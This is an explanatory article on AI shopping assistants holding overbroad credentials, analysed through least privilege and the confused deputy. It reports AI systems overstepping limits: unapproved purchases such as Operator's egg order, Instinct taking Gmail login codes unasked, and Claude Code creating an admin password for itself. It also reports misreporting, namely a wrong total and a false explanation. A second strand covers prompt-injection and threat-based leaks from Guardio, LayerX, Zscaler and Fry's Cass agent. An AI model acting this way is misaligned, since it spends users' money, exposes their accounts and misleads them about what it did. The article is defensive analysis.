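# Overbroad credentials for AI assistants and the unauthorised purchases and bookings that followed

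## What a password or saved card authorises

An AI assistant, or agent, carries out tasks for a user on websites and in apps, such as comparing prices, booking a table, cancelling a subscription or paying for groceries. To do these in the user's name, it needs a credential. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) defines a credential as data that a system accepts as evidence of identity or authority. Passwords, one-time codes, logged-in browser sessions, access tokens and card numbers are all credentials. Shops and banks built their password logins for people, so a login gives access to everything the account holder might want to do, which is usually much more than the agent's task requires.

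Assistants in use in late 2026 include Muse from Meta, Dots from OpenAI, Instinct from a startup led by Noah Shinn, and Grok Bot from SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor. OpenClaw is free software that people run on their own computers. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk’s answer to Claude Cowork* describes its November 2025 release as the breakout moment for agents of this kind.

Nearly 40% of Instinct's users link a credit card within their first three weeks, Shinn told a conference in San Francisco, according to Inc. Russia. Meta says over a quarter of Muse users have bought something through it, with an average order above $200. Both figures come from companies with a product to promote, and neither shows how many of the purchases the users wanted. People link cards so that the assistant can do more for them. *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*, in Hindustan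 Times, describes a personal agent without a calendar or a credit card as little more than a glorified chatbot.

### How an assistant gets into an account

The most direct way to give an assistant access to an account is with a password. A Muse user can type one into the assistant's browser, and according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it goes into secure storage, where Muse can use it without seeing it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes how dots can, with the user's approval, fill in a login from the user's 1Password vault or ChatGPT's own password manager. These measures protect the password, because a model that never reads it cannot repeat it in a chat or type it into a fraudulent page. But once a shop accepts the password, the assistant can do whatever the password permits, even if the model never read it.

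An assistant does not need the password if the browser is already logged in. After a login, a website normally stores a cookie, a small piece of data, in the browser and accepts it with each later request in place of the password. Software that controls the browser therefore also controls the account, as OpenClaw's documentation warns in *Browser control risks*. By default, OpenClaw uses its own browser profile. OpenClaw's *Browser login* recommends the user's everyday profile only when existing logins matter and the user is at the computer, and it recommends that the user sign in by hand. An earlier version of that page said never to give the model credentials, while the later one allows it for tasks the owner has authorised. Both versions give the reason that automated logins can trigger a site's defences against bots and lock the account. Signing in by hand avoids the lockout but still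 gives the assistant access to the account.

Grok Bot keeps login sessions on a cloud computer that all of a user's bots share, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok Bot* advises users to treat any login placed there as available to every bot. A user who signs in to an airline for a travel bot has therefore also signed in the bot that sorts invoices.

When a user connects an app instead, they sign in at the service itself and agree to certain kinds of access. The service then issues a token, a string of characters that the assistant presents with its requests. The service can limit this access to part of the account. Muse users, for example, choose whether it may only read their mail or also send it. Quartz (2026) reported at the launch of ChatGPT's link to bank accounts that the chatbot could analyse balances and transactions but not move money. Many sites offer no such connection, so the assistant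 signs in as the user would. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) advertises this kind of work on platforms with "no clean API", meaning no tidy interface for programs.

Muse can pay through Link, a service of the payments company Stripe that generates a one-time card number, and Dots can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which hides the real card details from both the assistant and the shop. Meta and OpenAI both say that the user approves purchases first. But an assistant often doesn't need the user to provide a card, because many shops keep one on file and usually let anyone who is logged in charge it without entering it again. A user who gives an assistant the password for such a shop, even if only to look something up, has therefore also given it a way to pay.

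### Who is asking, and what they may do

Computer security distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which settles what that party may do. A login page combines the two. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of a person, or another agent outside the system, who makes a request. It defines authorising as granting a principal access to certain information, where a principal is the entity that holds permissions and is therefore the unit of accountability. A password is a secret string that authenticates a claimed identity, and that definition does not cover what the password's holder wants done on a particular occasion.

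When an assistant logs in with a user's password, the shop authenticates the user and permits everything the account offers, because it doesn't treat the assistant as a separate principal with fewer permissions. A card number shows little about who is using it and behaves more like what Saltzer and Schroeder call a capability, a ticket that grants access to whoever presents it (though theirs is unforgeable, and a card number is not). Anyone who presents the number can make roughly any purchase at any shop that takes the card, up to the card's limit and subject to the issuer's fraud checks.

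Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. If the user connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, with permission to check out, the token issued then still works. The company that runs the agent doesn't pass the instruction not to buy on to the shop, which receives a valid token and completes the sale. Every record of the sale may be accurate.

The classic rule against overbroad credentials is least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security (Levchenko, 2017), reprints the page where Saltzer and Schroeder stated the rule. Their main reason is that limiting privileges limits the damage from an accident or error, even when there is no attacker. It also makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit when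 someone investigates possible misuse.

The same page also contains the rule of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access for authority. An ordinary shop arguably satisfies this rule. A grocery site checks that each request comes from a session with the right to make it, and an assistant's request passes because the account holder has that right. A stricter check would change nothing, because the problem is how many rights the session has.

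Permissions also accumulate over time. Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, says in IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* that people open up permissions to solve one problem and then forget to close them. That is an executive's impression, not a measurement, but it fits how logins work, since finishing an errand does not make a session or token expire.

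### The confused deputy

A program with more privileges than it needs can cause a particular kind of harm when it works for someone else. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run, kept statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

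In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler got its licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and no way to specify which to use for each file. Extra checks on file names would not have solved this, because some users might have good reason to write in that directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive one in it. Hardy's remedy was capabilities. Instead of a file name, the user gives the compiler a ticket that both identifies a file and permits writing to it, so a user with no right to the billing file has no ticket for it.

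*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, applies the story to AI agents. The story fits closely when text on a web page steers the assistant, because a stranger then chooses the action and the user's login supplies the authority. It fits less closely when an assistant misreads its own user, because only one person's authority is involved. Even then, Hardy's remark about the licence applies. An assistant that guesses wrongly about what its user wants is a nuisance when it can only search, and it becomes expensive once somebody adds a login, even though the assistant itself hasn't changed.

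### Intended, granted and exercised authority

Three sets of actions make the problem more exact. Intended authority, I, is the set of actions the user meant to allow for the task. Granted authority, G, is the set that the credential makes possible. Exercised authority, E, is the set that the assistant actually carries out. An action here includes its particulars, so buying one carton of milk and buying forty are different actions. Then:

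- Excess authority = G − I, the actions that the credential permits and the user did not intend.
- Overreach = E − I, the actions that the assistant took and the user did not intend.

As long as the service enforces its own rules, an assistant can do only what some credential permits, so E lies inside G, and any overreach lies inside the excess. Overreach requires both an excess grant and an assistant that uses it, so removing either one is enough to prevent it. One can shrink G by narrowing the credential, or keep E inside I with a more reliable assistant or an approval step at which it must stop until the user agrees.

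OpenAI narrows the grant in at least one place. When Dots look for useful work in the background, their tools are read-only, so they cannot send messages or change anything in an app, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. This seems sensible on the model above, since I is very small when the user has given no instruction, and G should therefore be small too.

Narrowing a credential can block actions that the user wanted, which make up the set I − G. If this set is not empty, part of the errand fails. I is also hard to specify in advance. Someone who asks for a cheap flight may not have decided whether a six-hour layover is acceptable, so whether that booking belongs in I may still be undecided. An approval step handles this by asking the user to decide on each action in turn.

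In a hypothetical example, a user gives an assistant the password to a grocery account with a saved card and asks it to compare the shop's prices for twenty items with a rival's. The login permits at least the following.

| Action | Needed for the comparison? | Effect if the user did not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Search the catalogue and see prices | Yes | None |
| Fill a basket | Yes | Clutter |
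| See delivery slots and fees | Yes | None |
| Read past orders | No | Exposes the household's habits |
| Place an order | No | Charges the saved card |
| Raise the tip on an order | No | Charges the saved card |
| Join a paid membership | No | Charges the saved card, then renews |
| Set up a repeat order | No | Charges the saved card every week |
| Change the delivery address | No | Sends later orders elsewhere |
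| Cancel an order already placed | No | Loses the delivery |

G has ten members and I has three, so the excess has seven, four of which put charges on the card. The size of the excess doesn't measure risk, because it depends on how finely one divides the actions. "Place an order" could count as one action or as a separate action for every basket the shop could sell. The kind of action in the excess matters more.

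Suppose the assistant searches, fills a basket, notes the delivery fee and reports the total. It has done only what the user asked, and the seven other actions the login allows have gone unused, without harm. If it also checks out, under the same instruction and login, it has taken one action the user didn't ask for, and groceries are on their way. A real request to find eggs ended in an order in roughly this way. A login restricted by limited tokens and scopes so that it can't reach the checkout would prevent the second outcome. Giving the assistant no login might also prevent it, since many shops show their prices to anyone, and comparing prices at those shops requires no account access.

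A neighbour who takes someone's card to the shop also has very wide authority to spend. Mostly, the neighbour's own judgement keeps the spending within what the cardholder wanted. The neighbour knows that "see what eggs cost" does not mean "buy eggs", and would probably ring before spending $40. Engineers writing for @Scale (2026) about agents on Meta's own infrastructure called the agents' capacity to take into account work culture, risk and consequences "limited at best", though they were discussing production systems, so the remark applies only loosely to shopping. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), its chief executive, Karen Webster, likens letting an agent choose before checkout to giving a valet one has never met the whole key ring, including the house and office keys. Muse does have an advantage over most neighbours in that it shows its user a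 full record of what it has done.

A neighbour who overspends on someone's card owes the cardholder an explanation, and perhaps the money. According to *Is Instinct safe to use?*, an article by the security software seller Norton, Instinct's terms treat any purchase by the assistant as the user's own and leave the user to settle disputes with the merchant.

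## How far an assistant can reach from one login

The grocery login in the earlier example made ten kinds of action possible. The number an assistant can finish depends on which ones require fresh proof of identity, such as the password again, a code from the user's phone or the three digits on the back of the card. Practice varies between shops and countries, but services generally ask for it when someone seems to be stealing an account, and much less often when someone is only spending from it.

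### From the session to the charge

After a login, the site accepts the browser's cookie in place of the password until the session ends. Banks usually end a session after some minutes without activity. Shops often keep customers signed in for weeks, because a customer who has to look for a password may give up on the purchase. Many sites require a code when a login comes from an unfamiliar device, including an assistant's cloud computer the first time it is used. They usually don't require another code from that computer, so the check tends to happen at the first login, before anyone has decided to buy anything.

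*How to Detect Instinct's AI Agent*, published by the bot-detection company Fingerprint, describes Instinct as an assistant that can work on a task for hours, using a cloud computer that stays on and has a browser and stored credentials. It signs in as the customer, and if the site requires a code, it texts the user for it and types in the answer. A columnist who tried several agents for Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* found that Instinct, unlike its rivals, offers no live view of its browser and no way to take it over. A user who supplies the code therefore can't watch what the assistant does with the session.

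Paying with a saved card usually requires nothing beyond a logged-in session. Card-industry rules forbid shops to keep the three-digit security code after a payment, so a shop that wants the code has to ask for it each time, and many don't ask returning customers. In the European Union and Britain, the bank that issued the card must generally confirm an online payment with a second proof, often a tap in the banking app, although the rules exempt many small and low-risk payments. American banks have no such general duty and rely mostly on fraud checks that the customer never sees. Those checks compare a payment with the customer's habits, so they can easily miss an unwanted order from the usual shop to the usual address.

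One-click checkout removes the review page as well. Amazon patented the method in 1999. A single action orders an item using the card and address saved in the account, usually without a new identity check, which would defeat the purpose. This matters little to people, who generally know which button they meant to press, but an assistant that has misread its instructions misses the last page that would have shown the total and the address together before the charge.

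Similarly, an order to a saved address normally needs no extra proof, while an order to a new one often does. Amazon, for example, may ask for the full card number again before it ships to a new address. This is a sensible check against thieves, who want the goods delivered to themselves. But an assistant that buys something by mistake will probably have it sent to the user's home, which doesn't trigger the check.

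Shops and airlines hold store credit, gift-card balances and airline miles themselves, so spending them involves no card issuer, bank fraud check or prompt in a banking app. A login is often enough, though some airlines ask for a code at sign-in or before a member redeems miles. An assistant's own safeguards may have the same gap if they apply only to cards, as one Instinct user found when it spent her store credit without her approval, according to Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*. A flight bought with miles usually still requires a card payment for taxes and fees, which the bank can check, but that payment is only a small part of the price.

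An assistant can use a card saved with a shop only at that shop, but it can use a card stored in the browser to fill in a payment form on any site, including a fraudulent one. Whether the browser first requires a security code or a fingerprint depends on the browser and its settings.

### The inbox as a master key

When a service does ask for fresh proof of identity, it often does so by email. Password resets work the same way. The service emails a link to the registered address, and whoever opens it can choose a new password. The service treats anyone who can read the mailbox as the account holder. Some sites have dropped passwords and email a code or link at every login. An assistant with access to one mailbox can therefore get into a large share of the accounts registered to that address, including ones the user has never mentioned to it and may have forgotten.

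An assistant that can read a user's mail but not send it is limited in what it can do inside the mailbox, but it can still read login codes and reset links and use them to make changes elsewhere. Read-only access is therefore a weaker restriction for email than for, say, a bank account, where the balances can't be used to log in to anything. Mail permissions also tend to cover the whole mailbox. Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox* points out that an agent able to fetch a one-time code from Gmail can necessarily read everything else there.

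Furze's *Claude "Hacked" My Website (But It Didn't Go Rogue)* gives a first-hand account of the whole sequence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was controlling a browser on Furze's Mac Mini and needed to get into a WordPress website. It opened the login page and requested a one-time login link by email. The browser was already logged in to Furze's Google account, so Claude Code opened the mailbox, found the email, and clicked the link. It then created an application password for itself, a separate credential for programs, with the full permissions of Furze's administrator account. Such a password keeps working after the browser session ends, until someone revokes it.

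Some of the actions a credential makes possible produce new credentials, which complicates the earlier definition of granted authority, G, as the set of those actions. To find the real G, one has to start with the credentials the user handed over, add every credential that can be obtained with them, and repeat with the new ones until no more turn up. In Furze's case, a logged-in browser led to a login link, then to an administrator's session, and then to a lasting password. A list of the user's connected apps would show only the browser.

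Access to an inbox isn't enough to open an account that also requires a code from an authenticator app, a physical security key or a passkey, which is a login secret that stays on the user's own devices. Many banks send codes to the user's phone, which helps only if the assistant can't read them there. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!* recounts that in November 2026 Reuters reviewed internal posts in which Meta employees complained that Muse had mentioned messages from apps they had never connected. One employee found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said that Muse can access other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. Because text messages appear as notifications, an assistant with this permission might see codes sent by text, although newer versions of Android try to hide such codes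 from most apps.

Disconnecting the mailbox ends only part of this reach. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675*, Claire Vo, the founder of an AI product, reported that Instinct summarised her old emails three hours after she had disconnected it from Google, but nobody has confirmed that it still had access to her Gmail. Instinct had apparently kept copies. Old copies are a privacy problem, but they are much less useful for getting into her other accounts, because login codes and reset links normally expire within minutes or hours and a disconnected assistant can't collect new ones.

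### Mehdi Jamei's two cancellations

Business Insider reported that Mehdi Jamei asked the assistant Instinct to cancel his RSVPs to two events. It took a login code from his Gmail without asking him and used it to sign in. Its first explanation of how it had signed in was false.

Nobody seems to have lost money, and Jamei did want the cancellations. One could argue that he had allowed the login too, since he had connected his Gmail and asked for something that required logging in. If the assistant had texted him for the code, as Fingerprint describes, he might well have sent it.

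A service emails a code to check that the account holder is present and agrees to the login. When the assistant fetches the code itself, the login goes through without anyone asking the account holder, and the code becomes one more stored credential. A person asked to cancel a friend's dinner reservation would probably tell the friend if doing so meant going through their email first.

The false explanation is arguably the more worrying part, because only Jamei could tell that something unexpected had happened, and he depended on the assistant for the facts. The site had received a correct code in time and had no reason to notice anything. This doesn't show that the assistant intended to hide anything. Language models produce explanations of their own actions in the same way as they produce other text, so those explanations can be plausible but false. Either way, asking an assistant what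 it did is a poor substitute for a log of its actions. This is one case from one user, so it is weak evidence of how often Instinct collects codes on its own.

### When the instructions come from a web page

An assistant acts on text it reads during a task as well as on its user's request. A language model receives the user's instructions and the contents of a web page as one body of text, and it can't reliably distinguish commands from information. An attacker can exploit this by writing text that looks like an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. Yue Xiao, a computer scientist at the College of William & Mary, says in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) that it is relatively easy to steal personal data through OpenClaw in this way.

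Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib of the browser maker Brave warned that an attacker could put the instructions in an ordinary user comment on someone else's site, according to Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue*. They also described the danger as browser-wide. Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading what the user has open on another. An assistant that can see and click in every tab gets around this barrier because it can read an instruction in one tab and carry it out in the next, using whatever logins it finds there.

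The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* describes a 2026 test of six agents by the security company LayerX. The researchers presented the theft of login details as the next level of a game. The agents fetched the details from a code repository the user was signed in to and passed them to the pretend attacker. None of the six flagged a theft, and they reported that they had completed an objective. The stolen file was a harmless dummy, but a real attacker could aim the same trick at any signed-in account or at a password manager.

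The best-known shopping test is older and used no hidden instructions. In August 2025 the security company Guardio published *Scamlexity*, a set of experiments on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The researchers built a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and told the assistant to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs it put the watch in the basket, filled in the address and card stored in the browser, and completed the checkout without asking for confirmation. In others it refused, or stopped and left the checkout to the human. Guardio doesn't say how many runs ended each way, so the test shows that the failure could happen but not how often. Nobody stole anything in the test, and Perplexity has had more than a year to change Comet since.

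The user in this test had asked for a watch, so they had intended to authorise a purchase, but not a payment to a fake shop. A card saved in an account at the real Walmart would not have worked on the fake site, which is the practical difference between the two kinds of stored card.

Guardio tried two further scams. In one, Comet received an email that claimed to come from a bank, followed the link to a real phishing page and helped the user fill in the login form. Comet never had the user's bank password, but the user was about to give it to a criminal on Comet's recommendation. In the other, text that human visitors couldn't see led Comet to press a button that downloaded a file, which Guardio had made harmless. Guardio sells protection against scams and its report is written with some relish, but it also describes the runs in which Comet behaved well.

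Criminals have since tried something similar on the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, Zscaler, another security company, describes two live campaigns it found aimed at AI agents. The first used a website that posed as software documentation. Text hidden from human readers presented buying a $3 licence as a routine step in getting the software to work. The second impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to get AI systems to recommend the fake site as the real one.

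To measure the effect, Zscaler built an agent, gave it a browser and a means of payment with no spending limit, and ran it in a sealed environment without real money. Zscaler tested the agent with 26 language models. Four made the payment: two Llama models from Meta, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. In the DeBank test, no model accepted the fake site when the real one was available for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. Susceptibility varies by model and context, and an assistant that can check a site against a known good address has an advantage.

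Zscaler calls these results evidence of "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong. The websites were real, but the payments happened in the sandbox. A cryptocurrency wallet named on the scam site had received money, but in larger amounts than the site was asking for, and Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier scams. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a matching payment wouldn't prove that an agent had made it. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes financial losses to the campaigns, but Zscaler reports no loss through an agent.

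Hijacked authority can also pass from one agent to another. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a blog post about a compromise of Cline, a coding assistant. Developers had authorised Cline to act for them, and the compromise passed that authority to a second agent, which they had never evaluated or agreed to. The post compares this to the confused deputy problem, though it is perhaps closer to a deputy delegating its authority to another.

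### Hannah Fry's agent with a bank card

Hannah Fry, a British mathematician and broadcaster, built an agent on OpenClaw with Brendan Maginnis, who runs the software company Sourcery AI. She gave it a bank card and a couple of weeks to see what it could do, as she explains in the video quoted in Twyman's *Why AI Agents Are Either the Best or Worst Thing We've Ever Built*. The agent chose the name Cass, short for Cassandra.

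Fry first asked Cass to complain about a pothole in Greenwich. Cass found the right address and emailed the council, then also wrote to Fry's member of parliament, and signed with Fry's real name next to its own. Fry hadn't expected that, and Cass needed only an email account to do it.

According to Highload's *Агент OpenClaw отримав кредитну картку*, a Ukrainian report on the experiment, the team asked Cass to buy 50 paperclips. Cass found a good offer but ran into the shop's bot defences and never completed the purchase. The attempt used more than $100 worth of tokens, the units AI companies use to charge for their models. Fry's closing remark that Cass had spent hundreds of dollars on paperclips presumably refers to such fees, since the purchase never went through.

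For the last test, Fry joined a shared WhatsApp chat from a second phone number as "George". The team had told Cass not to share anything confidential with him. George then threatened to have Cass's memory erased unless it revealed everything it knew. Cass immediately gave up its passwords, logins and access keys and, according to Highload, posted them on a public website. The leak came after several other tasks and a staged threat, although Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* makes it sound like the first thing Cass did with the card. Neither account mentions anyone misusing the passwords.

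Maginnis blamed the combination of access to private information, an internet connection, and the ability to take instructions from untrusted sources. An assistant that runs errands online with someone's accounts will nearly always have all three. Cass also had an explicit order not to tell George anything, but one message from him was enough to override it.

### The largest possible loss

An assistant might buy something because it misread a request, because a web page deceived it, or because someone in a group chat made a threat. The shop receives the same session and the same saved card in each case. Although the cause affects how likely a bad purchase is, the assistant's credentials determine how much harm the purchase can do.

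The expected loss from an errand is at most p × L, where p is the probability that the errand goes wrong and L is the largest loss that the assistant's credentials permit. Suppose a user hands over a grocery login with $25 in store credit and a saved card with $4,000 of unused credit, so that L is $4,025. If one errand in a hundred goes wrong, the expected loss is at most about $40. The user then connects a mailbox, which gives access to an airline account with 80,000 miles, worth perhaps $800, and another shop with a second card that has $6,000 available. L rises to $10,825 and the bound to about $108, although the errand hasn't changed. Halving the assistant's error rate would lower the bound to about $54, which is still more than before the user connected the mailbox.

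These figures are invented upper limits. Most mistakes would cost far less than L, a bank might block a large payment, and the user might get a refund. L can also include bills that don't go through a shop, such as Fry's $100 of model fees. But a user can lower L without knowing how the model works, whereas p depends on the assistant, the pages it reads and whoever is trying to fool it.

However, a lower L usually makes an assistant less useful. Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former chief security officer, says in The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) that the same access that makes agents productive can endanger their users. An expert whom Fortune (2026) interviewed about OpenClaw called this the fundamental tension in such systems.

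Restricting one kind of access also leaves the others unchanged. Shane Mac, a startup chief executive, gave a Grok Bot read-only access to his bank accounts and kept what he thought was a separate bot for his work chat. He told Mint that the first bot confused two groups with similar names and posted his balances to his colleagues. The read-only permission prevented the bot from moving money but did not limit who could see the balances.

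## A request to find eggs that ended in an order

The best-documented unauthorised purchase by an AI assistant is a carton of eggs. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, was testing Operator, an OpenAI assistant that worked in its own web browser. OpenAI had released it about two weeks earlier as a research preview for subscribers who paid $200 a month. *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025) recounts how Fowler gave Operator his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator needed logins for grocery delivery services to run the search, and Fowler supplied them without thinking of the credit cards he had saved there.

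Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a minimum order of $20. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it switched to Instacart, another delivery service, and clicked around without messaging him. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later the credit card app on his phone alerted him to a purchase on Instacart. He did not know how to stop Operator or whether it would buy anything else.

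The evidence that this happened is unusually good. Fowler had the card alert, the itemised charges and a photograph of the eggs that arrived, and OpenAI agreed that Operator had made a mistake. But every account originates with him. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* is based only on his column, and the NZ Herald version is a reprint.

### The bill

Operator paid $13.19 for a dozen large white eggs, more than twice Mercato's price. The full bill was:

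13.19 (eggs) + 3.00 (tip) + 3.00 (priority fee) + 7.99 (delivery) + 4.00 (service) + 0.25 (bag) = $31.43

The eggs were 42% of the total. Fowler could not work out why Operator had added the tip and the priority fee. Delivery sites often suggest a tip in advance, so Operator may have left one in place. It did turn down an Instacart membership. At Mercato, four cartons would have met the minimum and cost $23.96 before any delivery charge.

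After the purchase, Operator reported a total of $19.68, which was $11.75 too low. Fowler thinks Instacart's checkout screen probably hid some of the fees. That can't be the whole explanation, because no combination of the six charges adds up to $19.68. Operator may have picked up an earlier estimate or misread a digit. It had made a similar mistake when Fowler asked it to look in his account with Comcast, his internet provider, for a cheaper plan. It reported a plan at $13 a month, but the page showed "-$13", meaning $13 less than he was paying. When Fowler asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator got it right.

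The wrong total might also help explain the choice of shop. It is just under the $20 that Mercato required, so Instacart would have looked cheaper if Operator was already working from the wrong total. This is a guess, and it wouldn't explain why Operator bought anything.

### From finding to buying

Fowler meant Operator to search the shops, fill a basket where necessary to see a price, and report back. Those actions make up the intended authority, I. The logins granted far more, so G also contained placing an order, tipping, paying for faster delivery and joining a membership. The exercised authority, E, included the search, the tip, the priority delivery and the order. The overreach, E − I, is therefore the tip, the priority delivery and the order. Only the order mattered, since a tip and a priority fee cost nothing until someone places an order. The membership was in G but not in E.

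The misreported total doesn't fit into these sets, because an assistant needs no credential to give its user a wrong number.

Comparing egg prices took Operator through almost all the steps of buying them. The full price of a delivery includes fees that shops often show only at checkout, next to the button that places the order. Fowler had also given Operator an address, logins and permission to fill a basket. Each of these helps with comparing prices, but an order requires nothing more than these and a saved card.

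The request was slightly ambiguous because "find" can mean "get", as when someone asks a friend to find them a taxi. OpenAI had also promoted Operator as a way to order groceries, and Instacart was one of its launch partners. The model may have learned to treat an order as the normal end of a grocery task, although OpenAI hasn't published enough about its training for anyone to check this.

But the wording can't be the full explanation. In the Comcast request, Fowler also asked Operator to find something cheaper and gave it a login, yet it reported a plan without signing him up. OpenAI's rule on purchases also applied when the user did want to buy, so even if Fowler had asked Operator to buy eggs, it should have checked with him before placing the order.

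### The approval step that Operator missed

At launch, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that Operator should ask for approval before finalising any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. The rule also appeared in Operator's system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything. Johann Rehberger extracted the prompt, and Willison (2025) published part of it in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* less than two weeks before the egg order. The model had to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with external side effects, including purchases, and was not to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding items to a cart.

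This is a reasonable way to avoid pestering the user, but the model has to recognise the final step. OpenAI's description doesn't suggest that the browser locked the order button until the user agreed. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company had trained the model to ask, and in its own tests the model did so 92% of the time when it should have.

Fowler writes that Operator "went rogue" and broke out of its guardrails. It seems more accurate to say that it failed to follow an instruction, since there is no sign that it had to get around a barrier. The system card treats such failures as model mistakes, separate from harmful requests by users and attacks by websites. Its example of a bad purchase is the wrong pair of shoes, but that user wanted to buy shoes, while Fowler had only asked Operator to find eggs.

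Under another of OpenAI's safeguards, Operator was supposed to hand the browser back to the user whenever a site required a password or payment details. Instacart already had Fowler's card, so it didn't ask for one. If it had, Operator would have had to hand control back to Fowler, and he would have found out about the purchase before it went through.

The other safeguard was watch mode, which paused Operator on sensitive sites, such as email services, when the user became inactive or left the page. Operator kept going on Instacart after Fowler had walked away, so the site apparently didn't count as sensitive.

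OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which implies that there were other cases, though it didn't say how many. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask the user.

OpenAI has not published an account of why Operator skipped the confirmation, and several explanations fit what Fowler saw:

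- Operator took the request to find eggs as permission to buy them.
- It mistook the order button for an intermediate step. This is plausible given how badly it read prices.
- It lost track of the rule during a long series of clicks.
- It produced a question that, because of a software fault, never reached Fowler.

The remedy depends on which of these is true. For example, better training on ambiguous requests wouldn't prevent a lost message. Fowler wasn't watching and could reconstruct only part of what happened, and nobody has published a log of Operator's clicks. The case shows that the approval step could fail in ordinary use, but not why it did.

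### Which single change would have prevented the order

Four things went wrong: Operator treated a research request as an errand, Fowler overlooked the saved cards, the approval step failed, and Operator misread the total. Some contributed more than others. The table changes one circumstance at a time and keeps the rest the same.

| Change | Would it have prevented the order? | Could Operator still compare prices? |
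|---|---|---|
| Fowler adds "do not buy anything" | Probably, if Operator obeys | Yes |
| Instacart has no saved card | Almost certainly | Yes, if the site shows fees without a card |
| Operator has no Instacart login | Almost certainly | Perhaps not |
| Operator asks before ordering | Yes, if Fowler reads the question | Yes |
| Operator pauses when Fowler leaves | Probably | Yes, but he has to stay and watch |
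| The bank asks before it pays | Yes, if Fowler refuses | Yes |
| Operator reads the total correctly | Probably not | Yes, and more accurately |

Removing the saved card looks like the best of these options for a price comparison. It works even if Operator misinterprets the request, and it interferes little or not at all with the search. Withholding the login is just as safe but might have ended the search, since Operator needed logins to look for prices. An explicit instruction not to buy is the easiest change to make, but Operator had already failed to follow one written instruction about purchases and might have failed to follow another.

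Fowler's card company sent an alert to his phone within minutes of the payment, too late to prevent it. If the message had instead asked him to approve the payment beforehand, he could have stopped it. He doesn't mention trying to dispute the charge afterwards.

A working approval step would have protected Fowler because he didn't want to buy eggs at all. Someone who did want them would have been less protected, because they might have approved an order for $19.68 and then paid $31.43. The misread total had little to do with Fowler's loss, but it could defeat an approval step that relies on the assistant's own summary, so the user needs to see the shop's total.

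AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, published in July 2025, describes a more reassuring test of Operator. The writer asked it to shop for a laptop, flights and groceries, and it prepared the purchases and waited for permission. But Operator couldn't have completed them anyway, because the writer never supplied the necessary logins or payment details. The test is therefore better evidence for withholding credentials than for the approval step.

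### OpenAI's purchase rule since Operator

A few months after the egg order, OpenAI moved Operator from a model based on GPT-4o to one based on its newer o3. OpenAI gave the new version extra training on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. In its safety documentation for the new model, OpenAI kept the stated aim that Operator ask before submitting a purchase.

In July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into a new assistant, ChatGPT agent, and later closed the Operator website. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI made much the same promise as before, saying it had trained the assistant to ask explicitly for permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as purchases. It also acknowledged that the overall risk was higher than with Operator because the new assistant had more tools and more users.

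ChatGPT agent is no longer available either, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, which refers users to ChatGPT Work, a service for longer tasks with a browser that runs in the cloud. According to an early version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, this browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, and a task stopped if a site required either. These limits would have prevented an order like Fowler's, but also any search that required a login.

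The browser can now sign in to websites and stay signed in for later tasks until the logins expire, so the later version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* relies more on approval. It states that ChatGPT will ask for confirmation in the chat before it makes a payment or confirms a booking. Users can let the browser open every website without asking, which OpenAI advises against, but ChatGPT will still ask for confirmation before a payment.

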